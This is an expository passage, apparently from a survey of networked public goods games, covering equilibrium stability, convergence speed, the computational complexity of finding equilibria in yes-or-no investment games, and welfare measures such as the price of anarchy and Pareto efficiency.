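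Allouch points out the main weakness of the condition, which is that the permitted range may be very narrow. In a network of two groups of 100 people, where each person is linked to everyone in the other group and no one in their own, people would have to spend more than 99 per cent of any extra income on the public good. Some kinds of network avoid this problem. Suppose each person belongs to two clubs, any two people share at most one club, and people are neighbours if they share one. Then λ_min is never below −2, so it is enough for γ′ to stay between 0.5 and 1, however large the network.

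### Which equilibria survive a small disturbance

When there are several equilibria, some are much more fragile than others. In the earlier circle at δ = 0.6, everyone investing 0.4545 is an equilibrium. If A and C raise their investment to 0.47, B and D respond by cutting theirs to 0.436. A and C then raise theirs to 0.477, B and D cut theirs to 0.428, and the deviation grows by a fifth at each step until B and D invest nothing. At δ = 0.4, a similar deviation would shrink by a fifth at each step.

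To define stability, Bramoullé and colleagues let everyone adjust continuously towards their best reply, at a speed equal to the remaining distance:

dx_i/dt = max(0, 1 − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j) − x_i

An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if, after any small enough disturbance, investments stay close to it and eventually return. This adjustment always increases the potential, so the asymptotically stable equilibria are the potential's isolated local maxima. The equal profile on the circle at δ = 0.6 is a saddle point, so it is unstable. The potential falls if everyone raises or lowers their investment together, but it rises if A and C invest more while B and D invest less.

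If every non-investor receives strictly more than 1, a small disturbance does not make them start investing. Only links among investors then matter, and the equilibrium is stable exactly when

|λ_min(G_A)| < 1/δ

A and C have no link between them, so their lowest eigenvalue is 0 and the equilibrium in which only they invest is stable. A unique equilibrium is always stable. Once δ is above the threshold for the whole network, at least one person invests nothing in every stable equilibrium. The only unstable equilibrium on this circle is the one in which everyone invests the same amount. Economists would select it if they assumed, as they often do to simplify a model, that identical people behave identically.

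At δ = 1, many free riders receive exactly 1, so the test needs more care. Bervoets and Faure report that Bramoullé and Kranton found in 2007 that an equilibrium is stable only if it is specialised and every free rider has at least two investing neighbours. The equilibrium where only Ben invests fails this condition. If he cuts back to 0.9, Ann and Cleo each add 0.1. Ben then receives 0.2 and cuts back to 0.8, and this continues until he stops investing. The equilibrium where only Ann and Cleo invest meets the condition, because a small cut by either still leaves Ben with more than enough.

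By this standard, many networks have no stable equilibrium at all. When two people are each other's only neighbours, any split of a total of 1 between them is an equilibrium. After a small disturbance they return to a total of 1, but perhaps with a different split, so no single split is stable. Bervoets and Faure argue that one should look instead at the whole connected set of equilibria, which they call a component. A component is stable if adjustment from any nearby point leads back to it, though not necessarily to the same equilibrium. For the two neighbours, the set of all splits is stable.

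They prove that every network has at least one stable component at δ = 1. Such a component must contain a specialised equilibrium. In each of its specialised equilibria, every investor and the free riders who have no other investing neighbour must all be linked to one another. If two of these free riders are not linked, both can step in when the investor cuts back, which gives the investor a reason to cut back further, as happens to Ben.

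In the row of four, the chain of equilibria from BD through AD to AC passes the test at every specialised equilibrium, so the chain as a whole is stable, although no single point on it is. People would keep returning to a total of 2, while the division of the work drifted. A network can also have several stable components of equilibria, so stability does not always determine which one people end up in. Five of the six connected networks of four people have only one stable component, compared with 68 per cent of connected networks of ten people. Nineteen of the networks of ten have six stable components.

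These results depend on people adjusting gradually or one at a time. Suppose two neighbours at δ = 1 invest 0.6 and 0.3, and both switch to their best replies at the same time. They move to 0.7 and 0.4, then back to 0.6 and 0.3, and repeat this cycle forever. If each moved only part of the way, their investments would settle.

### How long it takes

Even a stable equilibrium is of limited use as a prediction if people take too long to reach it. Misiak and Dziubiński studied this in February 2026 for their process of one random switch at a time. Near a stable equilibrium, the distance to it eventually shrinks at least as fast as

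(1 − (1 + δλ_min(G_A))/n)^t

where t is the number of individual moves. On the circle at δ = 0.4, this allows about 23 rounds of four moves for a deviation to shrink to a hundredth of its size. At δ = 0.49 it allows about 230. Convergence is slow just below a threshold because there is little to pull people back, and just above it because people leave the equilibrium that has become unstable only slowly.

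The speed of convergence depends on which parts of the network remain active, so the eigenvalues of the whole network do not determine it. A star of five people has the same eigenvalues as a circle of four plus one person with no links. In simulations, convergence slowed sharply near δ = 0.5 on the circle but not on the star, where the centre had already stopped investing at a lower δ.

Misiak and Dziubiński show that for δ between 0.618 and 1, in nearly all cases, the investors in a stable equilibrium form separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Each member of a group of k people invests 1/(1 + (k − 1)δ). In the row of four at δ = 0.8, one person invests alone and a pair invest 0.56 each.

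Simple equilibria can still take a long time to reach. In a row of five people with δ = 0.99, the two at each end may begin to settle into a pair. The person in the middle invests nothing at first because both pairs supply enough. As the pairs approach balance, the amount the middle person receives from them falls towards 0.995, just short of 1, and the middle person starts to invest. Both pairs then break up, and everyone moves to the only equilibrium, in which the first, third and fifth people invest 1 each. Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle. About 21 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs on the row of five converged slowly.

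In larger networks one reshuffle can set off another. Misiak and Dziubiński construct networks in which this happens any number of times, and they prove that for every δ between 0.618 and 1, a suitable choice of network makes the expected waiting time arbitrarily long. In the row of five, investments can barely change for many rounds before the person in the middle begins to invest, so an observer could wrongly conclude that the row had already reached an equilibrium.

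## Yes-or-no investment: when an equilibrium exists and how hard it is to find

When people choose amounts, every network has an equilibrium, even if they may take a long time to reach it. When each person can only invest or abstain, there may be no equilibrium to reach. Yu and colleagues show this with two linked people, A and B. In a numerical version of their example, each pays 3 to invest:

| | Benefit with 0, 1, 2 investors | Extra benefit from investing if the other abstains | Extra benefit from investing if the other invests |
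|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 7 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1, 5, 7 | 4 | 2 |

A invests only if B does, and B invests only if A does not. If both invest, B wants to stop, and then A does too. When neither invests, B wants to start, and then A does too, so both are investing again.

A and B have different benefit functions, but there may be no equilibrium even when everyone has the same one. In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, three people in a row share a benefit function in which the first investment adds 1.5, the second 3.5 and the third 0.5. Their costs, from left to right, are 1, 2 and 3. The person on the left always invests. The person in the middle invests only if exactly one neighbour does, and the person on the right invests only if the middle one does. If the right-hand person invests, the middle one has two investing neighbours and stops. The right-hand person then stops too, which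 makes the middle one want to invest again.

### Why a quick general test is unlikely

In a small network we can try every profile. Three people have only eight possible profiles, but a hundred have about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to try. Checking a single profile is easy, because we just count each person's investing neighbours and see whether the person's choice fits that count.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check. A method is quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a quick method for solving any one of them would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Many scheduling and routing problems that people have worked on for decades are NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method for solving NP-complete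 problems exists, but nobody has proved it.

Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a yes-or-no game has an equilibrium is NP-complete. Their proof converts a problem already known to be NP-complete, deciding whether a network contains an independent set of at least k people, into a question about equilibria.

Suppose everyone in the network has best-shot preferences, so that they invest only if no neighbour does. One more person, Tess, is then linked to everybody, and she wants to invest if at least one but fewer than k of the others invest.

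Tess abstains in any equilibrium. If she invested, everyone else would have an investing neighbour and would abstain, but Tess does not want to invest alone. So the others play an ordinary best-shot game, in which the investors form a maximal independent set. This set has at least one member, so Tess is content to abstain only if it has k or more. Any equilibrium therefore gives us an independent set of at least k people.

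Conversely, if the network has an independent set of k people, we can extend it to a maximal one. If exactly the people in this maximal set invest, nobody wants to switch, including Tess. A quick test for equilibria would therefore be a quick test for large independent sets.

On a star with five outer people, Tess rules out the equilibrium in which only the centre invests when k is 2 or more. If k is 6, she also rules out the other equilibrium, so the game has none, although it would always have one without her.

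Tess has far more links than most real people, but the problem is hard even when everyone has only a few neighbours. Maiti and Dey (2020), in *On Parameterized Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Game*, proved that it remains NP-complete when everyone has exactly three neighbours and there are only two kinds of player. It is also hard when distances are short, since everyone in the network with Tess is at most two steps from everyone else.

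### Networks on which the problem is easy

In a complete network, the number of investors is almost all that matters. If m people invest, each investor has m − 1 investing neighbours and each abstainer has m. Yu and colleagues' test divides people by what they would want in each role:

- someone must invest if they would not be content to abstain, that is, if b_i(m + 1) − b_i(m) > c_i;
- someone must abstain if they would not be content to invest, that is, if b_i(m) − b_i(m − 1) < c_i;
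- everyone else can do either.

An equilibrium with m investors exists exactly when nobody falls under both of the first two headings, at most m people must invest, and at most n − m must abstain. Checking these conditions for every m takes about n² steps.

For example, suppose five people have the concave benefits used earlier, where successive investments add 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but their costs are 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. With m = 3 investors, the person with the lowest cost must invest and the two with the highest costs must abstain. The other two can do either, so there is an equilibrium in which both invest. There is no equilibrium at m = 2, because three people must invest, or at m = 4, because four people must abstain.

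Maiti and Dey pointed out a mistake in an earlier version of this test, and Yu and colleagues then corrected it. If everyone has the same benefit function and only costs differ, a complete network always has an equilibrium. We can find one by adding people in order of increasing cost until the next person would not want to join.

Trees, which are networks without cycles, need a different method. Yu and colleagues pick any person as the root. Everyone else then has one parent, the neighbour on the way to the root, and any other neighbours are their children. The method goes through the network twice.

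The method first works from the outermost people to the root, making a small table for each person. The table lists the combinations of that person's choice and their parent's choice that allow the person and everyone further out on their branch to play best replies. Only the number of investing children matters, so the method doesn't need to check every combination of the children's choices. If two children have to invest and three others can do either, the number of investing children can be anything from two to five, and the method checks whether any of these makes the person's own choice a best reply. It then picks a choice for the root and works back outward, giving each person a choice that fits their parent's. The number of steps is roughly the number of people times the largest degree.

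In the row of three with costs 1, 2 and 3, let the right-hand person be the root. The left-hand person invests whatever the others do. The table for the middle person therefore has two entries: invest if the root abstains, and abstain if the root invests. The root wants to do the same as the middle person, but they act differently in both entries, so there is no equilibrium.

Maiti and Dey extend both methods to networks that are nearly trees or nearly complete. If a network has d more links than a tree, they try every combination of choices for the people at the ends of those extra links, and run the tree method on the rest each time. There are at most 4^d combinations, so ten extra links require at most about a million runs, however many people are in the network. The same bound holds for a network that is d links short of complete.

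*A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yang and Wang, 2021) covers two wider families of networks. The first is networks of bounded treewidth. Treewidth measures how large the groups must be to cover a network with overlapping groups arranged like a tree. For any fixed treewidth the paper's method is quick, but the power of n in its running time grows with the treewidth. A hardness result of Maiti and Dey suggests that this is unavoidable unless the largest degree is also small. The second family includes both trees and complete networks. Each network in it divides into groups, such as households, whose members are all linked to each other and have the same neighbours outside the group. Merging each group into a single point leaves a network with no circles.

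### When everyone has the same preferences

Suppose now that the network can have any shape but everyone has the same benefit function and the same cost. If benefits are strictly convex, each person invests when at least a certain number of their neighbours do. Unless that number is zero, nobody investing is an equilibrium. To find another, Yu and colleagues start with everyone investing, remove anyone with too few investing neighbours, and repeat until nobody else drops out. If anyone is left, it is an equilibrium for exactly these people to invest. With a cut-off of two, this procedure removes everyone in a row, starting from the ends, but nobody in a circle.

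Without convexity, identical preferences help much less. Maiti and Dey show how to imitate different preferences by giving people extra neighbours who have only one link each and always invest. Suppose everyone has three ordinary neighbours, people of one kind get two extra neighbours, and people of the other kind get six. The first kind then always has between two and five investing neighbours, and the second between six and nine. Both kinds can therefore follow the same rule and still behave differently, because the rule can have one behaviour for two to five investing neighbours and another for six to nine. The problem is therefore NP-complete even if everyone has the same preferences and at most nine neighbours.

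Yu and colleagues had given a hardness proof for identical players, but Yang and Wang found a counterexample to it and gave a new proof. The new proof uses a game in which players are indifferent if exactly three neighbours invest and otherwise prefer to abstain. If anyone invests in equilibrium, the investors therefore form a group in which each member has exactly three neighbours, and it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains such a group.

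This repair relies on people being indifferent between investing and not investing. In *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, Gilboa and Nisan (2022) exclude such ties and ask which investment degree sets D, shared by everyone, make the problem hard. If people want to invest only when exactly one neighbour does, nobody investing is an equilibrium, and they prove that deciding whether there is another is NP-complete. If people want to invest when at most one neighbour does, an equilibrium always exists and can be found quickly.

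Klimm and Stahlberg (2023), in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, settled two simple cases that Gilboa and Nisan had left open. They proved that an equilibrium always exists if people invest whenever the number of their neighbours who invest is at or below some cut-off, whatever the cut-off is, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete if people invest when either none or exactly two of their neighbours do. Gilboa (2023), in *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games*, independently proved the second result and settled every remaining case in which people invest only for a finite set of numbers of investing neighbours.

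Gilboa gives a network of nine people that has no equilibrium under this none-or-two rule. Five people stand in a row, and each pair of neighbours in the row has a friend in common who is linked only to those two. The friend invests only if the pair make the same choice, since the friend then has zero or two investing neighbours rather than one. Suppose one of the three inner people in the row abstains. On each side, the shared friend invests if the next person in the row abstains, and abstains if the next person invests. The inner person therefore has exactly two investing neighbours and would rather invest. So all three inner people must invest in any equilibrium, but then the middle one has four investing neighbours and would rather abstain.

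One infinite set, the even numbers, is easy for a different reason. If people want to invest exactly when an even number of neighbours do, then in equilibrium each person's choice (1 or 0) plus the number of their investing neighbours must be odd. Papadimitriou and Peng showed in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (2021) that this gives a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly.

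| Numbers of investing neighbours at which everyone wants to invest | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| From 0 up to a cut-off | There is always an equilibrium, and it is quick to find |
| From a cut-off upwards | Quick to decide |
| All even numbers | Quick to decide |
| Any finite, non-empty set that is not a run starting at 0 | NP-complete |

Concave benefits lead to a set in the first row, convex benefits lead to one in the second, and S-shaped benefits usually lead to one in the last. The problem is therefore easy in the two standard cases, concave and convex, and hard in the intermediate S-shaped case, which is just as plausible.

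### Reaching some equilibrium and finding the best one

When people invest up to a cut-off, no central computer is needed to find an equilibrium. Klimm and Stahlberg show that people reach one simply by switching to their best replies one at a time, from any starting point. Let t_i be the lowest number of investing neighbours at which person i no longer wants to invest. It can differ from person to person. The proof uses a potential function, as in the game with amounts, but here each switch lowers it:

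Φ = (number of links between investors) + Σ (t_i − ½), where the sum runs over abstainers

When person i starts to invest, the first part of Φ rises by n_i and the second falls by t_i − ½. Person i wants to start only if n_i is at most t_i − 1, so Φ falls by at least ½. It also falls by at least ½ whenever someone wants to stop and does so. Φ starts no higher than about 2n² and cannot go below zero, so within order n² steps no one wants to switch.

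In the best-shot game they finish even sooner. A person starts investing only when no neighbour invests. After that, no neighbour has a reason to start, so the investor never has a reason to stop. Each person therefore switches at most twice, first to stop and then to start.

The result depends on who moves first. Suppose a star network links one central person to five outer people, nobody invests at the start, and we pick people at random to switch. If we pick the centre first, only the centre ends up investing. If we pick an outer person first, which happens five times out of six, all five outer people end up investing.

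Finding a particular kind of equilibrium is much harder than finding any equilibrium at all. The best-shot equilibrium with the most investors corresponds to the largest independent set, and deciding whether some equilibrium has at least k investors is NP-complete. The equilibrium with the fewest investors is also hard to find. It has the highest welfare of any equilibrium because everyone gets the full benefit in all of them.

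A planner choosing for everyone would also face a hard problem. Yang and Wang prove that finding the profile with the highest total welfare, or the one in which the worst-off person does best, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Their proofs use benefit functions that can fall as more people invest, which the standard model does not allow. But maximizing total welfare is NP-hard even in the best-shot game, where welfare is highest when the investors form the smallest group such that everyone is in it or next to a member. Finding such a group is a classic NP-hard problem. Yang and Wang also show that both profiles can be found quickly on the two families of tree-like networks described earlier.

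Best replies may also take a long time to reach an equilibrium when some ties matter more than others. Klimm and Stahlberg let links differ in strength, so that a close friend's investment might count as much as ten acquaintances'. With cut-offs, an equilibrium still always exists, but finding one is PLS-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of finding a local optimum by small improvements. Nobody knows a quick general method for these problems. The earlier argument fails because Φ can now start at an enormous value and still fall by only ½ at a time. It still works if the link strengths are all small whole numbers.

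### Approximate equilibria

For networks and preferences outside the easy cases, Yu and colleagues propose a heuristic, which may work well but has no guarantee. People take turns switching to their best reply, choosing at random if they are indifferent. After each round, the program calculates ε, the most that anyone could gain by switching. It keeps the profile with the lowest ε and continues from there.

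They tested the heuristic on a Facebook network with about 4,000 people and 88,234 links, using random costs and benefit functions and rescaling payoffs to run from 0 to 1. Each game mixed people for whom investments were substitutes with people for whom they were complements, and they ran 1,000 games for each mix. Even in the worst cases, ε was below 0.02. When everyone was of the same type, the heuristic always found an exact equilibrium, on this network and on six artificial ones.

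An ε of 0.02 means that nobody could gain more than 2 per cent of the range of possible payoffs by switching. But people in this network have about 44 neighbours on average, so one person's own decision may affect their payoff much less than their neighbours' combined decisions do. A profile could therefore have a small ε even if it is far from any equilibrium.

### What hardness means for prediction

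Maiti and Dey write that NP-completeness "casts doubt on predictive power" of equilibria in these games. People who adjust to one another are in effect carrying out a computation. If they always reached an equilibrium in a reasonable number of moves whenever one existed, we could solve an NP-complete problem quickly by simulating them. So if no quick method exists for such problems, then however people adjust, there must be some networks that have an equilibrium but on which people don't reach one in a reasonable time.

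That does not show that real networks are like this. The proofs use networks built for the purpose, with people like Tess in the right places, and a problem can be NP-complete even if most of its everyday cases are easy. When everyone's investments are substitutes up to a cut-off, people reach an equilibrium quickly by looking only at their own neighbours, so it is reasonable to predict that they will end up in some equilibrium, though not which one. The prediction is much weaker if some people invest when others do while their neighbours free ride, as A and B do. They may keep switching, and an observer might not be able to tell whether they are moving towards an equilibrium or none exists.

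### One-way links and limits on sharing

Papadimitriou and Peng prove that with one-way links, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete even in the best-shot game. The equilibria are then the kernels of the network, for which Vašek Chvátal had proved the same result in 1973. Papadimitriou and Peng's proof uses one-way circles of three people, which have no equilibrium by themselves but do have one if someone outside the circle buys the good and shares it with a member. They translate a logical formula into a network in which each condition controls one such circle. The network has an equilibrium exactly when all the conditions can hold together.

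Papadimitriou and Peng also show that, if everyone has the same preferences and nobody is ever indifferent, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is easy in only three cases: investing doesn't pay when none of the people one benefits from invest, so nobody investing is an equilibrium; investing always pays; or investing pays exactly when an even number of the people one benefits from invest. For all other preferences the problem is NP-complete, including the cut-off rules that are easy when links run both ways.

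If people can randomise, there is always an equilibrium, but finding even an approximate one in the best-shot game is PPAD-hard. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a quick general method for finding one. If people instead choose how much to invest and benefit from the sum of investments, a network with one-way links always has an equilibrium without randomising, but finding one is also PPAD-hard.

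In the model that Deligkas and colleagues published in November 2025, links can run one way and a buyer chooses at most k people to share with. If all links run both ways, an equilibrium always exists despite this limit and can be found quickly. With one-way links, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for every k.

If everyone can reach everyone else by following links, there is a quick test for an equilibrium when k = 1, but the problem remains NP-complete when k is 2 or more. The earlier one-way circle from Ann to Ben to Cleo and back to Ann has no equilibrium, but adding a link from Ben to Ann creates one. If k = 1, Ben and Cleo can both buy and share with Ann. Nobody shares with Ben or Cleo, so neither wants to stop buying. If k = 2, Ben can buy alone and share with both of the others. For k = 1, Deligkas and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium always exists if the network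 has no one-way circles, or if people form two groups with links only between the groups.

Randomising helps in the same case, k = 1, where a computer can find a mixed equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the network. In the original circle of three, each person buys with probability 1 − c, where c is the price and going without means a loss of 1. Not buying then has an expected loss of c, the same as the price of buying. For k = 2 or more, finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

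Even when an equilibrium in definite choices exists, it can involve many more purchases than necessary. One purchase serves at most k + 1 people, and Deligkas and colleagues show that an equilibrium can have up to k + 1 times as many buyers as needed. For k = 1, the best equilibrium has no unnecessary buyers, but for larger k even the best one can have some. Suppose one person at the top can share with two people below, and each of those can share with two more. The person at the top has to buy because nobody can share with them. The two in the middle then free ride, so all four at the bottom must buy, for a total of five purchases. Three purchases would serve all seven people if the top person and the two in the middle bought, but the two in the middle have no reason to buy because the top person already shares with them.

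## How much welfare is lost, and why total investment is a poor measure of it

When everyone ends up with the same benefit, as in the example of shared purchases, we can compare two outcomes by counting the purchases. In most networked public goods games, total investment is not enough to compare outcomes. People may invest too little, several people may each invest in something that one of them could have supplied to all, or the investors may have few links, so that their investments help few others. The last two problems can make welfare low even when total investment is high.

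### One star, three failures

Take a star with one person in the centre, the hub, and four outer people, the leaves. A neighbour's unit is worth as much as one's own (δ = 1) and each unit costs 1. Someone with a total of z within reach gets a benefit of 2 ln(1 + z), where ln is the natural logarithm. A little more is worth 2/(1 + z) per unit, which equals the cost at z = 1, so the stand-alone amount is again 1. The star has two equilibria:

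| | Hub invests | Each leaf invests | Total | Hub's payoff | Each leaf's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: hub only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 5.93 |
| Equilibrium: leaves only | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3.22 | 0.39 | 4.76 |
| Highest welfare | 9 | 0 | 9 | −4.39 | 4.61 | 14.03 |

The last row follows because the hub's investment h reaches all five people. If the leaves invest nothing, welfare is 10 ln(1 + h) − h, which is highest at h = 9. At that point, a little more investment is worth 0.2 per unit to each person it reaches. A leaf's investment reaches only two people, so each unit would add 0.4 in benefits at a cost of 1.

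In the first equilibrium, the hub is the right person to invest, but it invests far too little. The second equilibrium has four times as much investment but lower welfare. Each leaf invests one unit, although a single unit from the hub would give all four leaves the same amount. The three extra units cost 3 and benefit only the hub, which gains 1.83 from having 4 units within reach instead of 1, so welfare is 1.17 lower.

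The second equilibrium also loses welfare because the leaves invest instead of the hub. If the hub invested the same total of 4, welfare would be 12.09. The second equilibrium falls short of the optimum by 9.26, of which 7.33 comes from who invests and 1.93 from how much they invest.

In the best-shot game on this star, welfare is 5 − c if only the hub invests and 5 − 4c if the four leaves do. Four investments are too many there, but with the logarithmic benefits they fell short of the optimal total of 9. Under-provision cannot happen in any equilibrium of the best-shot game, because everyone already has the full benefit and the only possible improvement is to get it with fewer investors. (Security can produce a different kind of excess, when one person's protection diverts attackers to others.)

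### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

The price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. If the price of stability is 1, some equilibrium is optimal, and people only need to coordinate on it. If it is higher, even the best equilibrium falls short of the highest possible welfare.

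For the best-shot star, the price of anarchy is (5 − c)/(5 − 4c) and the price of stability is 1. The price of anarchy is 1.5 at c = 0.5 and approaches 4 as c approaches 1. With logarithmic benefits, the price of anarchy is 2.94 and the price of stability is 2.36, and both grow with the number of leaves. With 99 leaves they are about 18.1 and 6.3, because the hub still invests at most 1 in equilibrium while its optimal investment rises to 199.

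These ratios depend on what level of welfare we count as zero. If each of the five people also had a fixed income of 10, their choices and the loss of 9.26 would stay the same, but the price of anarchy would fall from 2.94 to 1.17.

They also depend on whether we compare welfare or spending. *Why You Should Charge Your Friends for Borrowing Your Stuff* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) compares spending on goods that owners can lend, such as portable cribs or laboratory microscopes. If only direct neighbours can borrow, the model is the best-shot game, and the paper proves that both ratios can grow in proportion to the number of people.

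Their example has two linked hubs with the same number of leaves each. Two purchases, one by each hub, would serve everyone, but this is not an equilibrium because each hub would rather borrow from the other than buy. In any equilibrium, at least one hub does not buy, so all of its leaves must. With 100 people, the best equilibrium has 50 purchases, 25 times as many as necessary. But if the good is worth 1 to each person and costs 0.5, welfare is 75 in that equilibrium and 99 at the optimum, a ratio of only 1.32. For a good that costs c, the price of anarchy in welfare terms is below 1/(1 − c) in the best-shot game, since everyone gets a payoff of at least 1 − c in equilibrium and nobody can get more than 1.

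Shin and colleagues also simulated how many people end up buying. They started with no owners, let people switch to their best replies one at a time in random order, and averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Network | People | Fewest purchases that serve everyone | Average purchases in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 100 | 1 | 97.6 |
| Row | 100 | 34 | 43.5 |
| Karate club | 34 | 4 | 17.0 |
| Hamsterster, an online community of hamster owners | 1,858 | 241 | 970 |
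| Advogato, an online community of programmers | 5,155 | 806 | 2,643 |

The excess is small in the row, where nobody has more than two neighbours. In the three real networks, people buy 3 to 4.25 times as many goods as necessary. People with many links should buy, but they are the most likely to have a neighbour who already has. On the Hamsterster network, when the good costs half what it is worth, the average equilibrium still gives about 79 per cent of the highest possible welfare. If friends of friends can also borrow, the average number of purchases there falls to 188, although 65 would be enough.

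The worst equilibrium may be one that people are very unlikely to reach. Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, construct large best-shot networks in which everyone has d neighbours. In the best outcome, which is also an equilibrium, one person in d + 1 invests. In the worst equilibrium half of them do, so the price of anarchy is

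(1 − c/(d + 1)) / (1 − c/2)

At d = 100 and c = 0.5 this is 1.33. However, Hirvonen and colleagues show that if people start from random choices and switch to their best replies, the expected share of investors is at most about 2 ln(d)/d, or 9 per cent here. The welfare loss is then about 4 per cent instead of 25 per cent. People also miss the best equilibrium, because no procedure that uses only local information can find it on these networks.

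*Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2010) proposes a way to reach the equilibrium with the fewest investors even if the planner does not know the network. The method uses simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse outcome to avoid getting stuck. It is guaranteed to reach that equilibrium only in the limit of infinite time.

### Bounds for two related games

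When investments are complements, an exact formula exists for one standard model. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, considers people whose efforts make their neighbours' efforts more productive:

U_i = β_i x_i − x_i²/2 + Σ_j M_ij x_i x_j

Here β_i is how productive i is alone and M_ij is the strength of the link between i and j. Let ρ be the largest eigenvalue of M. If M is symmetric with no negative entries and ρ is below 1/2, the price of anarchy is

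(1 − ρ)² / (1 − 2ρ)

This is the worst case over all positive values of β_i, and it equals 1.125 at ρ = 0.25, 1.8 at ρ = 0.4 and 13 at ρ = 0.49. For example, on a circle of four with link strength 0.2 and every β_i equal to 1, ρ is 0.4. Each person invests 1.67 in equilibrium, but welfare is highest when each invests 5. Each product x_i x_j enters the payoffs of both i and j, but each person considers only their own payoff. A planner counts both, and so acts as if every link were twice as strong.

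The formula also requires everyone to have the same effort cost, the x_i²/2 in the payoff. Golub calls both this assumption and the symmetry of M strong, and treats the general case as an open problem. Dividing a person's payoff by a constant would make the costs equal without changing anyone's choices, but it would also change how much that person counts in welfare.

In *The Networked Common Goods Game* (2010), people divide a fixed resource among several goods. Suppose each of n people can put one unit into a private good or into a good that everyone shares. A unit is worth the same to the giver either way, so everyone choosing the private good is an equilibrium. If everyone chose the shared good, each person would benefit from all n units. When the benefit function is nearly linear, the price of anarchy grows almost in proportion to n.

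### Which equilibrium is best

On a star with δ = 1, the equilibrium in which only the hub invests has higher welfare whenever benefits are strictly concave. The extra units in the other equilibrium benefit only the hub, and each is worth less to the hub than it costs. On other networks, the welfare ranking of equilibria can depend on how quickly benefits level off.

Pandit and Kulkarni measure this for n people by

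σ = (b(n) − b(1)) / (c(n − 1))

with the stand-alone amount set to 1. This is the average value of the units beyond the first, as a share of their cost. If σ is close to 1, extra units are worth almost what they cost, and if it is close to 0, they are worth almost nothing. Pandit and Kulkarni vary σ without changing the value or slope of b at 1, so the equilibria stay the same and only their welfare changes.

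As σ approaches 1, the highest equilibrium welfare comes from the maximal independent set whose members have the largest sum of degrees. Each unit of investment then gives the investor and each neighbour a benefit about equal to its cost, so the net gain in welfare is roughly that cost multiplied by the investor's number of neighbours. This agrees with Bramoullé and Kranton, who found that specialisation can benefit society when the contributors are collectively linked to many people. As σ approaches 0, extra units add almost nothing, so the equilibrium with the lowest total cost has the highest welfare. In networks without circles, that is the specialised equilibrium with the fewest investors.

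In a row of six people, A to F, which of two equilibria is better depends on the benefit function. If B and E invest 1 each, everyone has a total of 1 from their own and their neighbours' investment, at a cost of 2. If A, C and E invest, the cost is 3, but B and D have a total of 2. The second equilibrium is better if raising someone's total from 1 to 2 is worth more than 0.5. With the benefit function 2 ln(1 + z), it is worth 0.81, so welfare is 6.94 with three investors and 6.32 with two. In the best-shot game, the increase is worth nothing, so the first equilibrium is better.

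Even equilibria with the same total investment can differ in welfare. In the row of four, the total is always 2, but with the same logarithmic benefits, welfare is 4.36 if A and C invest and only 3.55 if A and D do, because B then has one investing neighbour instead of two. The row belongs to a class of networks without circles in which each person either has only one neighbour or is linked to exactly one person with only one neighbour. Pandit and Kulkarni prove that only specialised equilibria can have the highest welfare in these networks.

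Equal sharing can do better on networks with circles. In the circle of four, it requires a total investment of 4/3, compared with 2 when two people invest, and it gives higher welfare if raising the investment available to someone from 1 to 2 is worth less than 1/3. With the logarithmic benefits, that increase is worth more than 1/3, so welfare is lower with equal sharing (4.21) than when two people invest (5.17). For values of σ between the extremes, Pandit and Kulkarni have no general rule for finding the best equilibrium.

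### A test for efficiency

Adding up payoffs lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss. At the welfare optimum on the star, the hub has a payoff of −4.39 and would not agree to invest 9 without compensation. Elliott and Golub (2019), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, use a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency. A profile is Pareto efficient if no other profile makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

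Their test uses a matrix of marginal benefits:

B_ij = (∂U_i/∂x_j) / (−∂U_i/∂x_i)

The numerator of B_ij is i's benefit from a little more investment by j. The denominator is the cost to i of investing a little more, minus i's own benefit from doing so. B_ij is therefore the number of units i would be willing to invest in return for one more unit from j. The diagonal entries are 0.

Elliott and Golub prove that a profile in which everyone invests something is Pareto efficient exactly when the largest eigenvalue of B is 1. They assume that payoffs are concave, that nobody's investment harms anyone else, and that every group includes someone who benefits when people outside it invest more. They also assume that investing more always makes the investor worse off, so nobody invests without an agreement.

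To see why the test works, let ρ be the largest eigenvalue of B. A theorem about matrices without negative entries guarantees positive numbers d_i such that Bd = ρd. Suppose each person i increases their investment by a small amount proportional to d_i. For every d_i that i gives, i receives benefits from the others worth ρd_i units of i's own investment. Everyone therefore gains from the increase if ρ is above 1, and from a cut in the same proportions if ρ is below 1. If ρ is exactly 1, the profile maximises a weighted sum of payoffs with positive weights for everyone, so nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

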